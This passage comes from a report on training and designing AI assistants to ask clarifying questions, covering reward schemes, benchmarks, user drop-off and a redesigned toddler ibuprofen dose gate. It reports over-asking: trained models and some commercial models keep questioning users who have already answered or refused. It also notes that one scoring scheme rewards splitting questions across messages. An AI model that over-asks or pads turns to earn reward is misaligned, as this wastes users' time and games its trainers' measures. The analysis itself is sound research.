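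With many facts there are too many orders to try them all, so ProMed samples orders at random. It then converts the Shapley values into weights that add up to 1, and rewards each question according to the weights of the facts it brings out. The conversion uses exponentials, so no fact gets a weight of zero. In this example, the two important facts get 39% each, but even the flavour gets 22%, so the model earns some reward for asking about it.

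After training with ProMed, Llama-3.1-8B got 59% of the questions right on a Chinese medical exam and 56% on an English-language one. The original model, answering without asking for more information, got 44% and 48%. The Shapley values account for only part of the improvement. When Ding and colleagues removed the Shapley weighting, the score on the English-language exam fell by about one percentage point, which is within the margin of error.

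### Rewarding the decision to ask

A model that never asks questions avoids every penalty for asking a bad one. CIGAsk therefore includes a second reward, based on whether the user's question was labeled complete. If a fact was missing, the model gains 0.3 for asking and loses 0.3 for not asking. If nothing was missing, it loses 0.3 for asking but gets no bonus for not asking.

| Version of CIGAsk | Asked when a fact was missing | Asked when nothing was missing | Quality of answers (F1) |
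| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both rewards | 87% | 26% | 0.795 |
| Only the reward for useful replies | 17% | 4% | 0.736 |
| Only the reward for deciding when to ask | 76% | 17% | 0.744 |
| Neither | 9% | 4% | 0.683 |

The second reward accounts for most of the increase in questions, and the first makes the answers that follow them better.

The full version still asks many unnecessary questions. At PACIFIC's rate of missing facts, it would question about 36 of every 100 users, and 22 of those 36 would already have given enough information. The method doesn't always have this problem. The same training led another small model, Gemma-2-9B, to ask about 81% of the incomplete questions and only 3% of the complete ones. Its answer quality was slightly lower, at 0.774, but a developer who cares about users' time might well prefer it. Each of these figures comes from a single training run, so another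 run could give a different balance.

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, use a checklist of missing facts for each question instead. Their benchmark, AskBench, removes details from exam questions and records what it removed. A second model judges each reply, plays the user, and reveals only what the assistant asks about. Their training uses these scores:

| What the model does | Score |
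| --- | --- |
| Answers while it should still be gathering facts | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the checklist | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the missing facts | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of them at once | 1.0 |
| Gives the right answer at the end | 1.0 |
| Gives a wrong answer at the end | −1.0 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

Zhao and colleagues report that this improved both accuracy and coverage of the missing facts, including in subjects outside the training. However, simply adding up the scores would reward the model for spreading its questions over several messages. A model that asks for the child's weight and the bottle's strength together, then answers correctly, scores 2.0. If it asks for them in separate messages, it scores 0.8 + 0.8 + 1.0 = 2.6.

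The checklist can also require too many questions. In one example, the missing facts about a patient with chest pain include age, diabetes, high blood pressure, sudden onset and the findings of a heart tracing. The model gets full marks only if it asks about all of them, even if the tracing alone would settle the diagnosis. Because the training conversations start from questions with a gap or a false claim, they also give the model little practice at answering complete questions without asking for more information.

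Without that practice, a model can become more likely to ask unnecessary questions, as ProMed did. On non-medical questions, it asked for clarification on 80% of the ambiguous ones, up from 60% before training, but answered only 34% of the clear ones directly, down from 48%. Ding and colleagues consider this caution desirable when the stakes are high, but it's harder to defend when a parent has already supplied the weight and the strength.

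*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens if the agent doesn't ask a particular question, instead of using labels or checklists. It runs an agent several times from the same point in a conversation, with the same simulated user. In some runs the agent first asks the question. In the others it continues freely and may ask something else.

value of the question = average result after asking it − average result after carrying on

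In the paper's example, an agent has to choose between two flights that arrive at different times. Suppose it picks a suitable flight in nine of ten runs after asking when the user has to arrive, and in five of ten without asking. The question is then worth 0.4, the difference between the two success rates.

This value changes during training. Hearing an arrival time doesn't help an agent that hasn't yet learned to use it, and requiring the agent to ask for it helps little once the agent does so unprompted. CLEAT therefore repeats the comparison as the agent improves. Meanwhile, a small "controller" model learns to predict the value of each possible question. In use, it asks the question with the highest predicted value, if that value is above zero. That threshold makes sense only if the result already includes a deduction for the user's time. Otherwise the controller will ask even when the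 answer would help only slightly.

With a small Qwen model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings that Huang and colleagues tested. On travel planning it scored 64%, against 50% for the next best method. Some leads were too small to mean much, such as 24.9% against 24.2% on telecoms support. CLEAT was also the best method on AskBench's incomplete questions, but it gave the right answer 48% of the time and resolved every missing point in only 35% of cases.

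### Questions the user can answer

Asking for the right fact doesn't help if the user doesn't know it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this problem using software bug reports, where a program can check whether an AI agent's repair works. They trained CLARITI, a small model that reads an incomplete bug report and writes questions for the user before a separate agent starts the repair.

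They first measured which kinds of missing information mattered most, again using Shapley values. Error messages scored highest, probably because they help the agent find the fault, although the estimates were too uncertain to rank them firmly. They then compared questions that users could probably answer with ones they couldn't. A user asked to "share the stack trace" (the program's record of where it crashed) can copy and paste it, but answering "What is the middleware execution order?" requires knowledge of the program's internal workings.

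CLARITI's reward gives equal weight to four criteria: the report doesn't already contain the answer, the question isn't generic, the user could answer it, and that kind of answer tends to help. A set of questions that fails an early check earns nothing for the later ones. This order prevents the model from earning credit by asking for facts the user has already given, which the user could easily repeat.

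| Who wrote the questions | Average number of questions | Bugs fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 was only three bugs in a test of 250 bug reports, so the two are best treated as equal. The saving in questions is more impressive. About errors specifically, CLARITI asked 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5. The agent fixed only 24.4% of the bugs without the reward for answerability, barely more than with no questions at all, and 32% without the reward for relevance.

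Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the full bug report contained the answer, and only 37% of CLARITI's questions qualified. A real user could often find an answer that wasn't in the full report, or might not understand a question that the report did answer. All 250 reports in the test were missing information, so the results also can't show whether CLARITI would avoid asking questions when a report is complete.

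### Users who may stop replying

An assistant should ask its most valuable question first if users might lose patience. Pranav M R and colleagues tried to teach this by training one version of their picture assistant with patient simulated users and another with simulated users who could stop replying at any point. They rewarded each version for the share of missing details it recovered.

Both trained versions became much better at asking questions. When users were patient and the assistant could ask one question for each missing detail, the original model recovered 28% of the details, the version trained with patient users recovered 78%, and the version trained with impatient users recovered 76%. When the assistants couldn't ask questions, they recovered only 14% to 18%, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses.

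Training with impatient users didn't help the assistant handle them. In a test with impatient users, the version trained with patient users recovered 69% of the details, and the version trained with impatient users recovered 66%. One likely reason is that the simulated users ran out of patience at random, so a good first question couldn't keep them answering longer. Pranav M R and colleagues suspect that real people stop once they feel they have said enough, which would explain why their human participants answered fewer questions from the better assistant.

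The training also fixed the number of questions in advance, so neither version practised deciding when it had enough information. This probably explains why both stopped asking too early when they were later allowed to choose when to stop. A developer who wants the model to make that decision has to include it in the training, as CIGAsk and CLEAT do.

### Simulated users are too helpful

All these methods except CLARITI train on simulated users, because they need thousands of conversations. In CLARITI, a judge model scored the questions by comparing them with the incomplete and full bug reports. CLEAT couldn't use real people even in principle, because nobody can repeat a conversation without remembering the first one. Only Pranav M R and colleagues tested their trained model in conversations with people.

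The simulated users know what they want and reveal it when asked. In CIGAsk, GPT-4o plays a user who answers in under 20 words and gives only the detail requested. In the experiments by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, the simulated user replies "That is irrelevant" when the background information doesn't answer a question. A real parent can't give that feedback. A parent who believes the dose depends on temperature will report the temperature, and the assistant won't learn that its question was irrelevant.

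Less reliable replies can change what a model learns. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o, which had simulated the user, with a much smaller model. Its replies matched the user's real meaning in only one of the eight cases they checked. The assistant trained with it asked for clarification on 46% of the incomplete questions instead of 87%, apparently because it had learned that asking wasn't worth much. Training with unreliable users could therefore lead a model to ask less, even if the developer wanted it to check replies more carefully.

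Simulated users also make mistakes that people don't. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) lists errors such as writing the assistant's side of the conversation as well as the user's. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes an attempt to make simulators more realistic by training them to predict what the person wrote next in real conversations.

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests how models cope with difficult users, using 6,120 short conversations with six types of simulated user. The correct choice is to answer after a precise reply or a refusal, and to ask another question after a reply that is vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong. The table shows how often four of the ten models chose correctly with five of the user types.

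| Model | Precise | Vague | Contradictory | Factually wrong | Refuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96.6% | 36.5% | 42.4% | 38.8% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 69.9% | 40.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 94.8% | 91.9% | 93.7% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 83.7% | 14.5% |

Qwen-2.5-7B tended to answer no matter what the user said, but a test with only precise users would have ranked it first among the ten models. Claude and Gemini had the opposite problem, and kept questioning users who had already replied clearly or had refused to say more. Luo and colleagues emphasise that models answer too early, but these results also show plenty of over-asking. The models are all more than a year old, and the benchmark didn't include any of the specially trained ones, so it is unclear how CIGAsk or CLEAT would handle such users.

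Luo and colleagues improved the results without training. Their ClarifyAgent uses separate prompts to list what is known, missing or contradictory, guess the user's type, and decide whether to ask again. With Qwen-2.5-7B, average accuracy rose from 57.9% to 88.0%, although accuracy with precise users fell from 96.6% to 85.3%. The agent had an advantage because its prompts named the benchmark's six user types. Real users don't fit six known types, and someone who gives a child's exact weight may still be vague about the bottle.

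The benchmark's rule for users who refuse to answer also doesn't suit every kind of missing information. If someone won't say what tone they want for a Valentine's card, the assistant may as well write one. If a parent won't check the strength of the ibuprofen, the assistant should stop asking, but it shouldn't guess the volume to give. It could give a conditional answer or refer the parent to a pharmacist. A developer who trains a model on difficult users therefore has to decide, for each essential fact, how the model should respond when the user won't supply it, and reward that response.

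## Asking so that people answer and do not leave

Simulated users reply because researchers instruct them to, but real users can ignore a question, answer half of it or close the app. A developer therefore also has to think about where to put a question, how to word it and how much typing the answer takes.

### Google's Wayfinding studies

In 2025, Google researchers studied how 163 Americans used chatbots to ask about their own health. *Towards Better Health Conversations* describes four studies of successive versions of a chatbot called Wayfinding AI, which the researchers designed to ask about the user's circumstances. In the first three studies, each participant tried two versions during a one-hour session with a researcher.

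The first study had ten participants. One version suggested causes for their symptoms immediately, with its questions underneath. The other, a gate, asked questions for at least four turns before suggesting any. Eight participants preferred the gate, and all ten answered its questions. One compared it to talking to a doctor and liked that "it wants to know more before jumping right into an answer".

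This is encouraging, but the participants had little reason to leave, since they had set aside an hour and a researcher was watching. The researchers had also told them not to act on the chatbot's information. They were in less of a hurry than a parent with a feverish child at night.

In the second study, 11 people compared Google's ordinary chatbot with a Wayfinding version that answered the user and asked questions in the same message. Six preferred the Wayfinding version and three the ordinary one, but only one of ten participants directly answered its questions. More often, they asked a new question. The answers were long, and the chatbot's questions sometimes appeared in the middle. Some participants hadn't noticed them, and one took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". Asking this way is little better than not asking when the assistant needs the information to answer, such as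 a bottle's strength to work out a dose.

Participants said they valued the long answers, so the researchers moved the questions instead of cutting the text. In the third study, 12 people tried two layouts. One was a single column with the questions directly below the answer. The other put the answer in a side panel, which left only the questions in the main conversation. Six people preferred the side panel and four preferred the single column. In one variant, the side panel stayed closed until the user pressed a button. Everyone preferred having it open, and some hadn't realised they could open it.

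In the fourth study, 130 people used the latest Wayfinding version and an ordinary Gemini model online, in random order and without knowing which was which. The Wayfinding version asked a clarifying question in 88% of its first replies, and the ordinary model in 8%. When participants compared the two, they preferred the Wayfinding version for helpfulness, relevance of its questions, understanding of their goals and tailoring to their situation. They were neutral on ease of use, efficiency and which one they would choose for a future question.

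The answer stayed visible in the side panel throughout, so this study tested answering and asking together rather than withholding the answer until the user replied. The ordinary model had no side panel, so the layout may account for some of the difference. Participants also had to spend at least three minutes with each chatbot, so the study can't show how many would have left.

The benefit of asking probably depends on the request. People asking about the cause of a symptom had longer conversations with the Wayfinding version (5.0 turns, compared with 3.3), but conversation length did not differ significantly for other topics. Someone who asks what a vaccine protects against doesn't need to describe their symptoms first.

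### How many people leave

The closest case with published figures to a chat assistant that withholds its answer is Symptomate, a free website that recommends a level of care only after the user finishes its questions. Visitors can choose a form with fixed answers or a chat run by a language model, and the same medical software selects the questions for both. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent Across Two Generations* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026) reports that 73% of people finished the form in 2025 (100,533 of 137,676), but only 54% finished the chat (16,357 of 30,491).

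People who finished the chat took about twice as long, a median of 8 minutes 21 seconds compared with 4 minutes 25 seconds. Waiting for the model to write its messages accounted for roughly a minute and a half of the difference. But people chose between the two, and the website invited them to "try chatbot", so some may have chosen the chat only out of curiosity. The comparison can't show that the chat itself made people leave.

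Other services had very different completion rates. Allen (2023) analysed a chatbot that collects a family's cancer history and then gives recommendations about hereditary risk (*User experience of a family health history chatbot*). *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec's Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform* covers the questions people answer before they chat with a counsellor. The table also includes a chatbot for ordering a COVID-19 test (*Engagement with a Chatbot-based Intervention*), a questionnaire on menstrual symptoms (*Real-World Evidence Shows Gaps in Awareness, Medical Help-Seeking, and Diagnosis*) and a questionnaire that opticians sent to patients with eye problems (*Real-World Evaluation of the Eye+Dot Online Triage Support Tool*).

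| Service | People counted | Share who finished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Symptomate, form | 137,676 who started | 73% |
| Symptomate, chat | 30,491 who started | 54% |
| Family cancer history | 11,065 who started | 39% |
| Questions before a crisis chat | 6,300 who answered the first question | 43% |
| Ordering a COVID-19 test | 309 who opened the chatbot | 55% |
| Menstrual symptoms | 3,546 who opened the questionnaire | 94% |
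| Eye problems | 244 who agreed to receive the link | 93% |

Much of this variation comes from differences in who started. The opticians' patients had already contacted the practice about a problem, and receptionists helped some of them over the phone. Many of the cancer chatbot's users came from advertisements and social media. Of those who started, 22% left at the greeting, and a third had left by the end of the introduction. About 58% of the rest reached the recommendations, after a median of more than ten minutes. Users of an AI assistant have already typed a request by the time it asks for missing information, so the losses at the chatbot's greeting are not a good guide to how many of them would leave.

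Leaving isn't always a failure either. After giving its recommendations, the cancer chatbot asked people to invite friends through Facebook, and 2,645 of the 3,841 who reached that request left there, already having what they came for. Search companies call it "good abandonment" when someone reads the answer on the results page and clicks nothing. This is hard to detect. For *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026), Microsoft researchers trained models to recognise successful searches from scrolling, clicks and rewording. Among searches that ended without a click, the models' balanced accuracy was 0.68, where guessing would score 0.5. Withholding the answer makes successful and failed visits easier to tell apart, because someone who leaves before receiving the answer can't have read it there, though they may have found it elsewhere.

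To calculate an abandonment rate, a developer needs the number of sessions started as well as the number completed. For example, *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service* reports that people completed 661,987 sessions of the NHS's online triage in April 2024, but that figure alone doesn't show how many people left.

Web search provides a lot of data on clarifying questions, but none on withholding results until people answer. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, sometimes shows a clarifying question with clickable answers above its results, so people can ignore the question and still see the results. In the data released with *MIMICS* (2020), 71,188 of 414,362 search-question pairs (17%) received any clicks. That isn't the share of people who answered, since Bing may have shown each pair to many people or only a few.

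Evidence on chat assistants is much thinner. Older conversation logs contain few examples because the assistants seldom asked anything. In the WildChat and Bing Chat logs analysed in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the assistants did. *Having Lunch Now* (2025) describes a chatbot that messaged 12 people about their daily plans. They left its last message unanswered in 109 of 336 conversations, but unlike users of an assistant that withholds its answer until they reply, they weren't waiting for anything. *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a user study in which clinicians searched medical records with an assistant. They and the assistant resolved 40 of 42 requests for clarification, 36 in a single round, though taking part in a study may have made the clinicians more cooperative.

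Some ChatGPT features already ask questions first. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* says that the system may ask clarifying questions before it begins its research. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI ChatGPT Shopping Research Tool Asks You Questions First* reported that the shopping tool asks about preferences before it recommends products. There don't appear to be any published figures on how many people answer these questions or leave. There is also no published rate for a general assistant that withholds a dose or a legal deadline, so the 20% in the earlier cost formula is invented. Developers have to measure their own rate, and should count everyone who saw the first question.

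### What makes a question easier to answer

Few researchers have randomly varied how an assistant asks, so most of the evidence compares different questions within the same service.

Those comparisons suggest that one badly chosen question can drive away more people than several easy ones. On the menstrual questionnaire, 0.2% of participants or fewer left at most questions after the third. In the Quebec service, at most 475 of 6,300 people left before the last question, which asked for a first name or an alias. More than half of the 5,825 who saw that question didn't answer it. Some may have had second thoughts about talking to a counsellor, which was the next step, but giving a name also made an anonymous conversation feel less anonymous. Of all the cancer chatbot's users, 2.9% left when it asked for relatives' names.

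The same two services show that a sensitive subject doesn't necessarily put people off. Few people left at the Quebec service's questions about suicide, presumably because they had come to discuss it. On the menstrual questionnaire, 0.4% of people left at the questions on contraception, more than at the others but still very few. People seem to tolerate a personal question if they can see how it relates to their request.

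A short set of questions is easy to finish and easy to repeat. *Patient Navigation Behavior in a Symptom-Based Self-Triage Mobile App* (Accorsi, Moreira and colleagues, 2025) describes a Brazilian hospital's app in which 90% of question sets took only one or two screens. Nearly two-thirds of the app's 62,006 users went through more than one set in the same session, and users first directed to an emergency department were more likely to do so. They may have had other symptoms to report or wanted a different result.

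Asking several questions in one message saves turns, but people may answer only one of them. In a conversation from the Google studies, a man asked about platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. The chatbot asked three questions at once, about his blood test, his symptoms, and his medical conditions and medicines. He gave only the test result, and mentioned three messages later that he was taking hydroxyurea, a drug that lowers the platelet count. In another conversation, the chatbot asked about watery eyes one question at a time and got a reply to each. Two examples are not enough to show that asking one question at a time gets more answers. A developer who puts two questions in one message can reduce the risk by giving each its own answer buttons, so that the software can detect which one the user skipped.

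Buttons also save typing. In the cancer chatbot, people answered yes-or-no questions in a median of 3.7 seconds and left at 0.08% of them, compared with 3.35% of questions that needed typed text. Part of this gap must come from the questions themselves, since a relative's name is harder to supply than a yes. *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (Jacobsen, Cox and colleagues, 2025) cites work linking open-ended survey questions to tiredness, skipped questions and dropping out.

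The number of answer buttons shown with a question seems to matter little. In *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020) analysed 74.6 million showings of Bing's clarifying questions. Questions with two buttons got slightly fewer clicks than average, and those with three, four or five got slightly more. Wording made a much larger difference. People clicked on an answer far more often when the question was specific, such as "Who are you shopping for?", than when it was general, such as "What would you like to know about this?" Some of that difference probably comes from the searches, because the shopping question only suits searches about shopping.

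Bing's users were also about twice as likely to click when a search had one meaning but several aspects as when it was ambiguous. That is encouraging for gates, which mostly deal with underspecified requests. People who typed a full question were 64% more likely to click than people who typed other searches. *ECLAIR* (2025), which describes a system for asking clarifying questions in AI assistants, similarly reports that users sometimes typed only keywords, and that guessing what they meant often gave them a better experience than asking. The system's interface answers first and points out the possible ambiguity. Someone who types "ibuprofen toddler dose" may expect search results and be surprised by a question.

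Giving a reason for a question probably helps, although none of these studies tested this separately. Some participants in Google's second study ignored the questions because they didn't think a good answer depended on them. An assistant that asks a parent what the label on the children's ibuprofen says could explain that one kind is twice as strong as another.

Showing progress makes sense for long forms. The cancer chatbot repeated its questions for every relative who had had cancer, and users couldn't tell in advance how many rounds there would be. Progress bars have had mixed effects in experiments with online surveys, and a bar that moves slowly at first can make more people give up. If the assistant has only two questions, it can say "two quick questions".

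The assistant also has to remember the replies. In *RealWorldShop* (2026), a benchmark for shopping assistants, assistants scored only slightly lower for clarification in sessions that ended early than in the others (1.25 compared with 1.43), but much lower for keeping track of what the user had said (0.23 compared with 0.98). The benchmark gives its users set personalities, such as "low patience", so its exit rates don't show how often the public would leave. But most people would be annoyed at being asked twice for a child's weight.

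Users need a way to say that they don't know. In *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), simulated users had no answer to 60% to 70% of the clarifying questions that models asked, and to at least 75% of those that asked only about location. Real people can also be uncertain about themselves. When the Quebec service asked suicidal users whether they planned an attempt in the next minutes or hours, 972 of 3,490 (28%) chose "unsure". The service then asked them more questions, while those who chose "yes" went straight into the queue with a priority rating. If the only choices had been yes and no, some of the uncertain people would have had to guess or leave.

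An "I don't know" option could make it easy for people to avoid looking for the answer. The evidence is poor. The cancer chatbot offered the option on only one question, about a relative's genetic test, where people took a median of 14.5 seconds and 0.28% left. People answered its ordinary yes-or-no questions faster, but those were also easier.

### A six-question gate rewritten as two

Suppose a British parent asks an assistant how much ibuprofen to give a toddler, and the assistant replies with six questions that all need typed answers. A developer could change the questions as follows.

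| Original question | Change | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is your child's name? | Drop it | It can't change the dose |
| How old is your child? | Put the age range in the answer | The NHS lists one dose for ages one to three |
| What does your child weigh? | Drop it, and refer parents of unusually small children to a pharmacist | 5 mL of the standard liquid suits most toddlers' weights |
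| What is your child's temperature? | Drop it | It doesn't change the NHS dose |
| Which ibuprofen do you have? | Keep it, but ask for the strength on the label | The wrong bottle can double the dose |
| Does your child have any health problems? | Keep it, but list the ones that matter | Some children shouldn't have ibuprofen without advice |

The assistant's new first message could look like this, subject to review by a clinician:

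> Call 999 now if your child is struggling to breathe, is very hard to wake, is having a fit, or has a rash that doesn't fade when you press a glass against it.
>
> Button: One of these applies
>
> I have two quick questions, because one kind of children's ibuprofen is twice as strong as another and some children shouldn't take it.
>
> What strength is on the label?
>
> Buttons: 100 mg in 5 mL / 200 mg in 5 mL / Another strength / I can't find it
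>
> Does your child have any of these: asthma, chickenpox, a heart, kidney, liver, stomach or bleeding problem, a past reaction to a painkiller, or another medicine they are taking? Or are they drinking very little?
>
> Buttons: No / Yes / Not sure
>
> Button: I'd rather not answer

The warning is a statement because people dislike answering obvious emergency questions. In *What helps patients access web-based services in primary care?*, a patient complained about an online form that asked "Are you breathing?" and "Has your heart stopped?" But a warning alone isn't enough. The American government's Coronavirus Self-Checker told people to call 911 for life-threatening symptoms before it asked anything. *Engagement With the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Coronavirus Self-Checker* (Shah, Oyegun and colleagues, 2023) analysed 16.7 million completed conversations, and people still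 reported such symptoms in nearly 2 million of them. The button under the warning lets a parent who carries on reading report a red flag without everyone else having to answer another question. If the parent presses it, the assistant repeats the instruction to call 999 and asks nothing more.

The second question can cover many conditions at once because a "yes" to any of them leads to the same advice. If asthma and chickenpox called for different advice, the assistant would have to ask about them separately. It doesn't ask when the child had the last dose, because the parent can apply the rule about how long to wait between doses without telling the assistant the time.

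| Reply | What the assistant does |
| --- | --- |
| 100 mg in 5 mL, and "No" | Says that a child aged one to three can have 5 mL from a bottle marked 100 mg in 5 mL, up to three times in 24 hours and at least 6 hours apart. If the child is small for their age, the parent should check with a pharmacist first |
| 200 mg in 5 mL | Tells the parent not to use this bottle, which is for children of seven and over, and to ask a pharmacist for the standard one |
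| Another strength, or "I can't find it" | Asks for a photo of the label, or refers the parent to a pharmacist |
| "Yes" or "Not sure" to the second question | Tells the parent to ring a pharmacist or 111 before giving any ibuprofen |
| "I'd rather not answer" | Gives the provisional answer below |

The full answer repeats the strength so that the parent can compare it with the bottle again. This matters because *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that people spend less time checking an answer after an assistant has asked them questions. The parent can see that answering "No" gets a dose, so the second question won't catch everyone.

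For parents who decline to answer, the assistant gives a conditional answer, with the conditions before the number:

> If the label says 100 mg in 5 mL and nothing on the list applies to your child, the usual amount for ages one to three is 5 mL. Leave at least 6 hours between doses, and give no more than three in 24 hours. If you aren't sure about the label or the list, or your child is small for their age, ring a pharmacist or 111 before giving any.

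The provisional answer is less safe than the gate but safer than letting the parent guess. If everyone who would otherwise have left took it, the gate's average cost would fall from 2.5 to 1.2. This estimate uses the invented values from the earlier cost formula and assumes that 30% of affected parents miss the conditions.

The developer has to decide how prominent to make the last button. Google's third study suggests that people will miss an answer if they don't realise they can open it. But if the provisional answer appears in the first message, parents may skip the questions, as most participants did in the second study. A plainly labelled button below the questions is a reasonable compromise. To test it, the developer can randomly assign parents to the old or new version and count how many in each group answer the questions, press the button or leave. If most parents press the button,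 answering the two questions is still too much trouble, or parents don't see why the questions matter.

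## Dealing with false and incomplete answers

When the assistant asks two questions before giving a toddler's ibuprofen dose, the parent can see that answering "No" gets the dose. But a wrong "No" isn't necessarily a lie. The parent may not know that the child's wheezing counts as asthma, or may not want to discuss a stomach problem with a chatbot. A developer who treats every wrong answer as dishonest will annoy honest users without getting better information.

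### Not knowing, holding back and lying

| Why the reply is wrong | Example | What is likely to help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user doesn't know | A parent assumes that the bottle is the standard strength | An easier question, or a photo of the label |
| The user holds back | A man who wants a painkiller doesn't mention how much he drinks | Saying why the question matters and who will see the reply |
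| The user lies to get a result | A mother says that her 22-month-old is two | Making the lie less useful, or checking the reply |

Only the mother is tailoring her answer to get past the assistant's question. As the first section explained, people have little reason to do this when their answer only determines the dose, but they may when it determines whether the assistant gives them a dose at all.

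A user will be tempted to lie if the answer is worth more to them than the harm they expect from lying plus the risk of being caught. They may greatly underestimate that harm. The mother of the 22-month-old may think the age rule exists only to protect the company from lawsuits. If the assistant explains the medical reason for the rule, she may decide not to lie.

### Telling an AI less than a doctor

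People may hold back more when they think a machine will read their reply. The University of Würzburg's press release *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) describes an experiment by Moritz Reis and colleagues, published in *Nature Health*. They asked 500 people to write symptom reports for an unusual headache and for flu-like symptoms. Participants believed that either a chatbot or a doctor would read the reports.

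Reports meant for a chatbot were less suitable for judging how urgently the person needed care. They were also about a tenth shorter, averaging 228.7 characters compared with 255.6. The effect appeared among participants who had the symptoms at the time too, so it wasn't just a result of asking healthy people to pretend.

A difference of 27 characters is about five words, enough for "it came on very suddenly", the detail that changed GPT-4o's advice in the Oxford headache example. But the missing words could just as easily have been padding, so the drop in suitability is the more important result, though the release doesn't give its size. The participants were also writing reports, not having a conversation in which the reader could ask for more. The researchers recommend showing users an example of a good description and having the AI ask for missing details, as a gate already does.

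They suggest that people doubt that an AI can understand what is unique about their case, distrust its diagnoses or worry about privacy. None of these is a motive for gaming, since the participants had nothing to gain from a shorter report.

Patients also worry about privacy when they fill in online forms for human readers. For *The use of online consultation tools for common mental health conditions*, Archer, Kessler and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 patients and 20 practitioners around Bristol. Some patients gave limited information because they didn't know whether a receptionist, a nurse or a doctor would read it. A few struggled to put their problem into words. Others found that "writing it is easier than saying it", so people don't always reveal less in writing than in conversation.

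*Unintended consequences of online consultations* (Turner, Morris and colleagues, 2021) reports similar worries from an earlier set of interviews, and recommends telling patients who reads the form, how staff review it and what happens next. An assistant can give users the same kind of information in a sentence, provided that it's true. A company that stores health answers or shows them to staff shouldn't imply otherwise to get fuller replies.

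*Barriers and Facilitators for Information Exchange during Over-The-Counter Consultations in Community Pharmacy*, a study of eight focus groups, found that customers were less likely to share information when they asked for a particular product than when they asked about a symptom. Someone who asks an assistant for the dose of a named medicine may likewise see its questions as an obstacle.

### Weight-loss medicines bought online

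The incentive to lie is much stronger when the reply determines whether someone can have a medicine. Prescribers generally supply weight-loss injections only to people above a certain body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A thinner person who wants the drug has a reason to claim a higher weight, and a prescriber relying on an online questionnaire can't see them. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Staying safe with online pharmacies* lists eating disorders among the things a prescriber should explore. Someone with an eating disorder may be especially keen to get the drug and especially at risk from it.

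In February 2025, Britain's pharmacy regulator, the General Pharmaceutical Council, tightened its *Guidance for registered pharmacies providing pharmacy services at a distance*, which lists medicines that prescribers shouldn't supply on the basis of a questionnaire alone. The list includes antibiotics, opioids, weight-loss medicines and medicines that are dangerous in overdose. The prescriber has to verify what the person reported or, if that isn't possible, direct them to another service that can assess them. The guidance isn't statute, but the regulator can take action against pharmacies that don't meet the standards behind it.

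The right kind of check depends on the fact being checked. For many of the listed medicines, a timely two-way conversation can be enough. For weight-loss medicines, the prescriber must verify weight, height or BMI independently of the customer's own report, such as by video, in person, from medical records or through the customer's GP. A phone call isn't enough, presumably because the customer would only be repeating the same claim.

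The Pharmacist reports that photos from the customer aren't adequate evidence either, although the guidance's passage on weight-loss medicines mentions only phone calls. Photos can be faked, and according to a headline in Chemist+Druggist's *‘Widespread concerns’*, the regulator took action after online pharmacies accepted AI-generated images from people seeking these drugs.

The rule shows that the regulator considered self-reported weight too unreliable, but it doesn't show how many customers lie. Much of the public case for it rests on individual incidents. The law firm CMS mentions one in *Increased regulation of high risk and weight loss medication*, in which a "tick box" online questionnaire featured in an official report on preventing future deaths. That report was published four days before the guidance.

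### Codeine at the pharmacy counter

Codeine is an addictive opioid painkiller that British pharmacies can sell without a prescription, in packs of up to 32 tablets and for no more than three days' use. A customer who is dependent on it has a reason to give the pharmacist reassuring answers.

*Over-The-Counter Codeine* (Mody, Kirkdale and colleagues, 2020) describes a card about the risks of codeine, given to staff at the pharmacy chain Boots to use when customers asked for the drug. In 97.4% of the 3,993 conversations that staff recorded at 24 pharmacies, the customer bought the codeine product they had asked for. Of the 347 customers staff recognised as frequent buyers, 5.5% left without any painkiller, compared with 1.1% of the others.

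These figures show how rarely a conversation changed the outcome, but they don't show how often customers lied, because nobody checked their replies. Most of the sales may have been appropriate. The frequent buyers who left without buying anything may have reconsidered, felt embarrassed or gone to another shop. The study also had no comparison group without the card, and several of the researchers worked for Boots.

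Most evidence of determined gaming is anecdotal. Chemist+Druggist describes a former NHS employee, interviewed for a television documentary, who ran up £8,000 of debt buying 20 boxes of codeine a week. In a survey reported in *The misuse of codeine containing medicines*, 84 of the pharmacy professionals who replied (94.4%) recognised that patients could buy codeine from several pharmacies. This figure measures professional opinion rather than how many patients do so.

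### Trying again in online triage

The best figures come from the Brazilian hospital app mentioned in the previous section. A user chooses one of 17 complaints, answers a few questions and is told to go to an emergency department or join a queue for a video appointment. The user can then start again with a different complaint.

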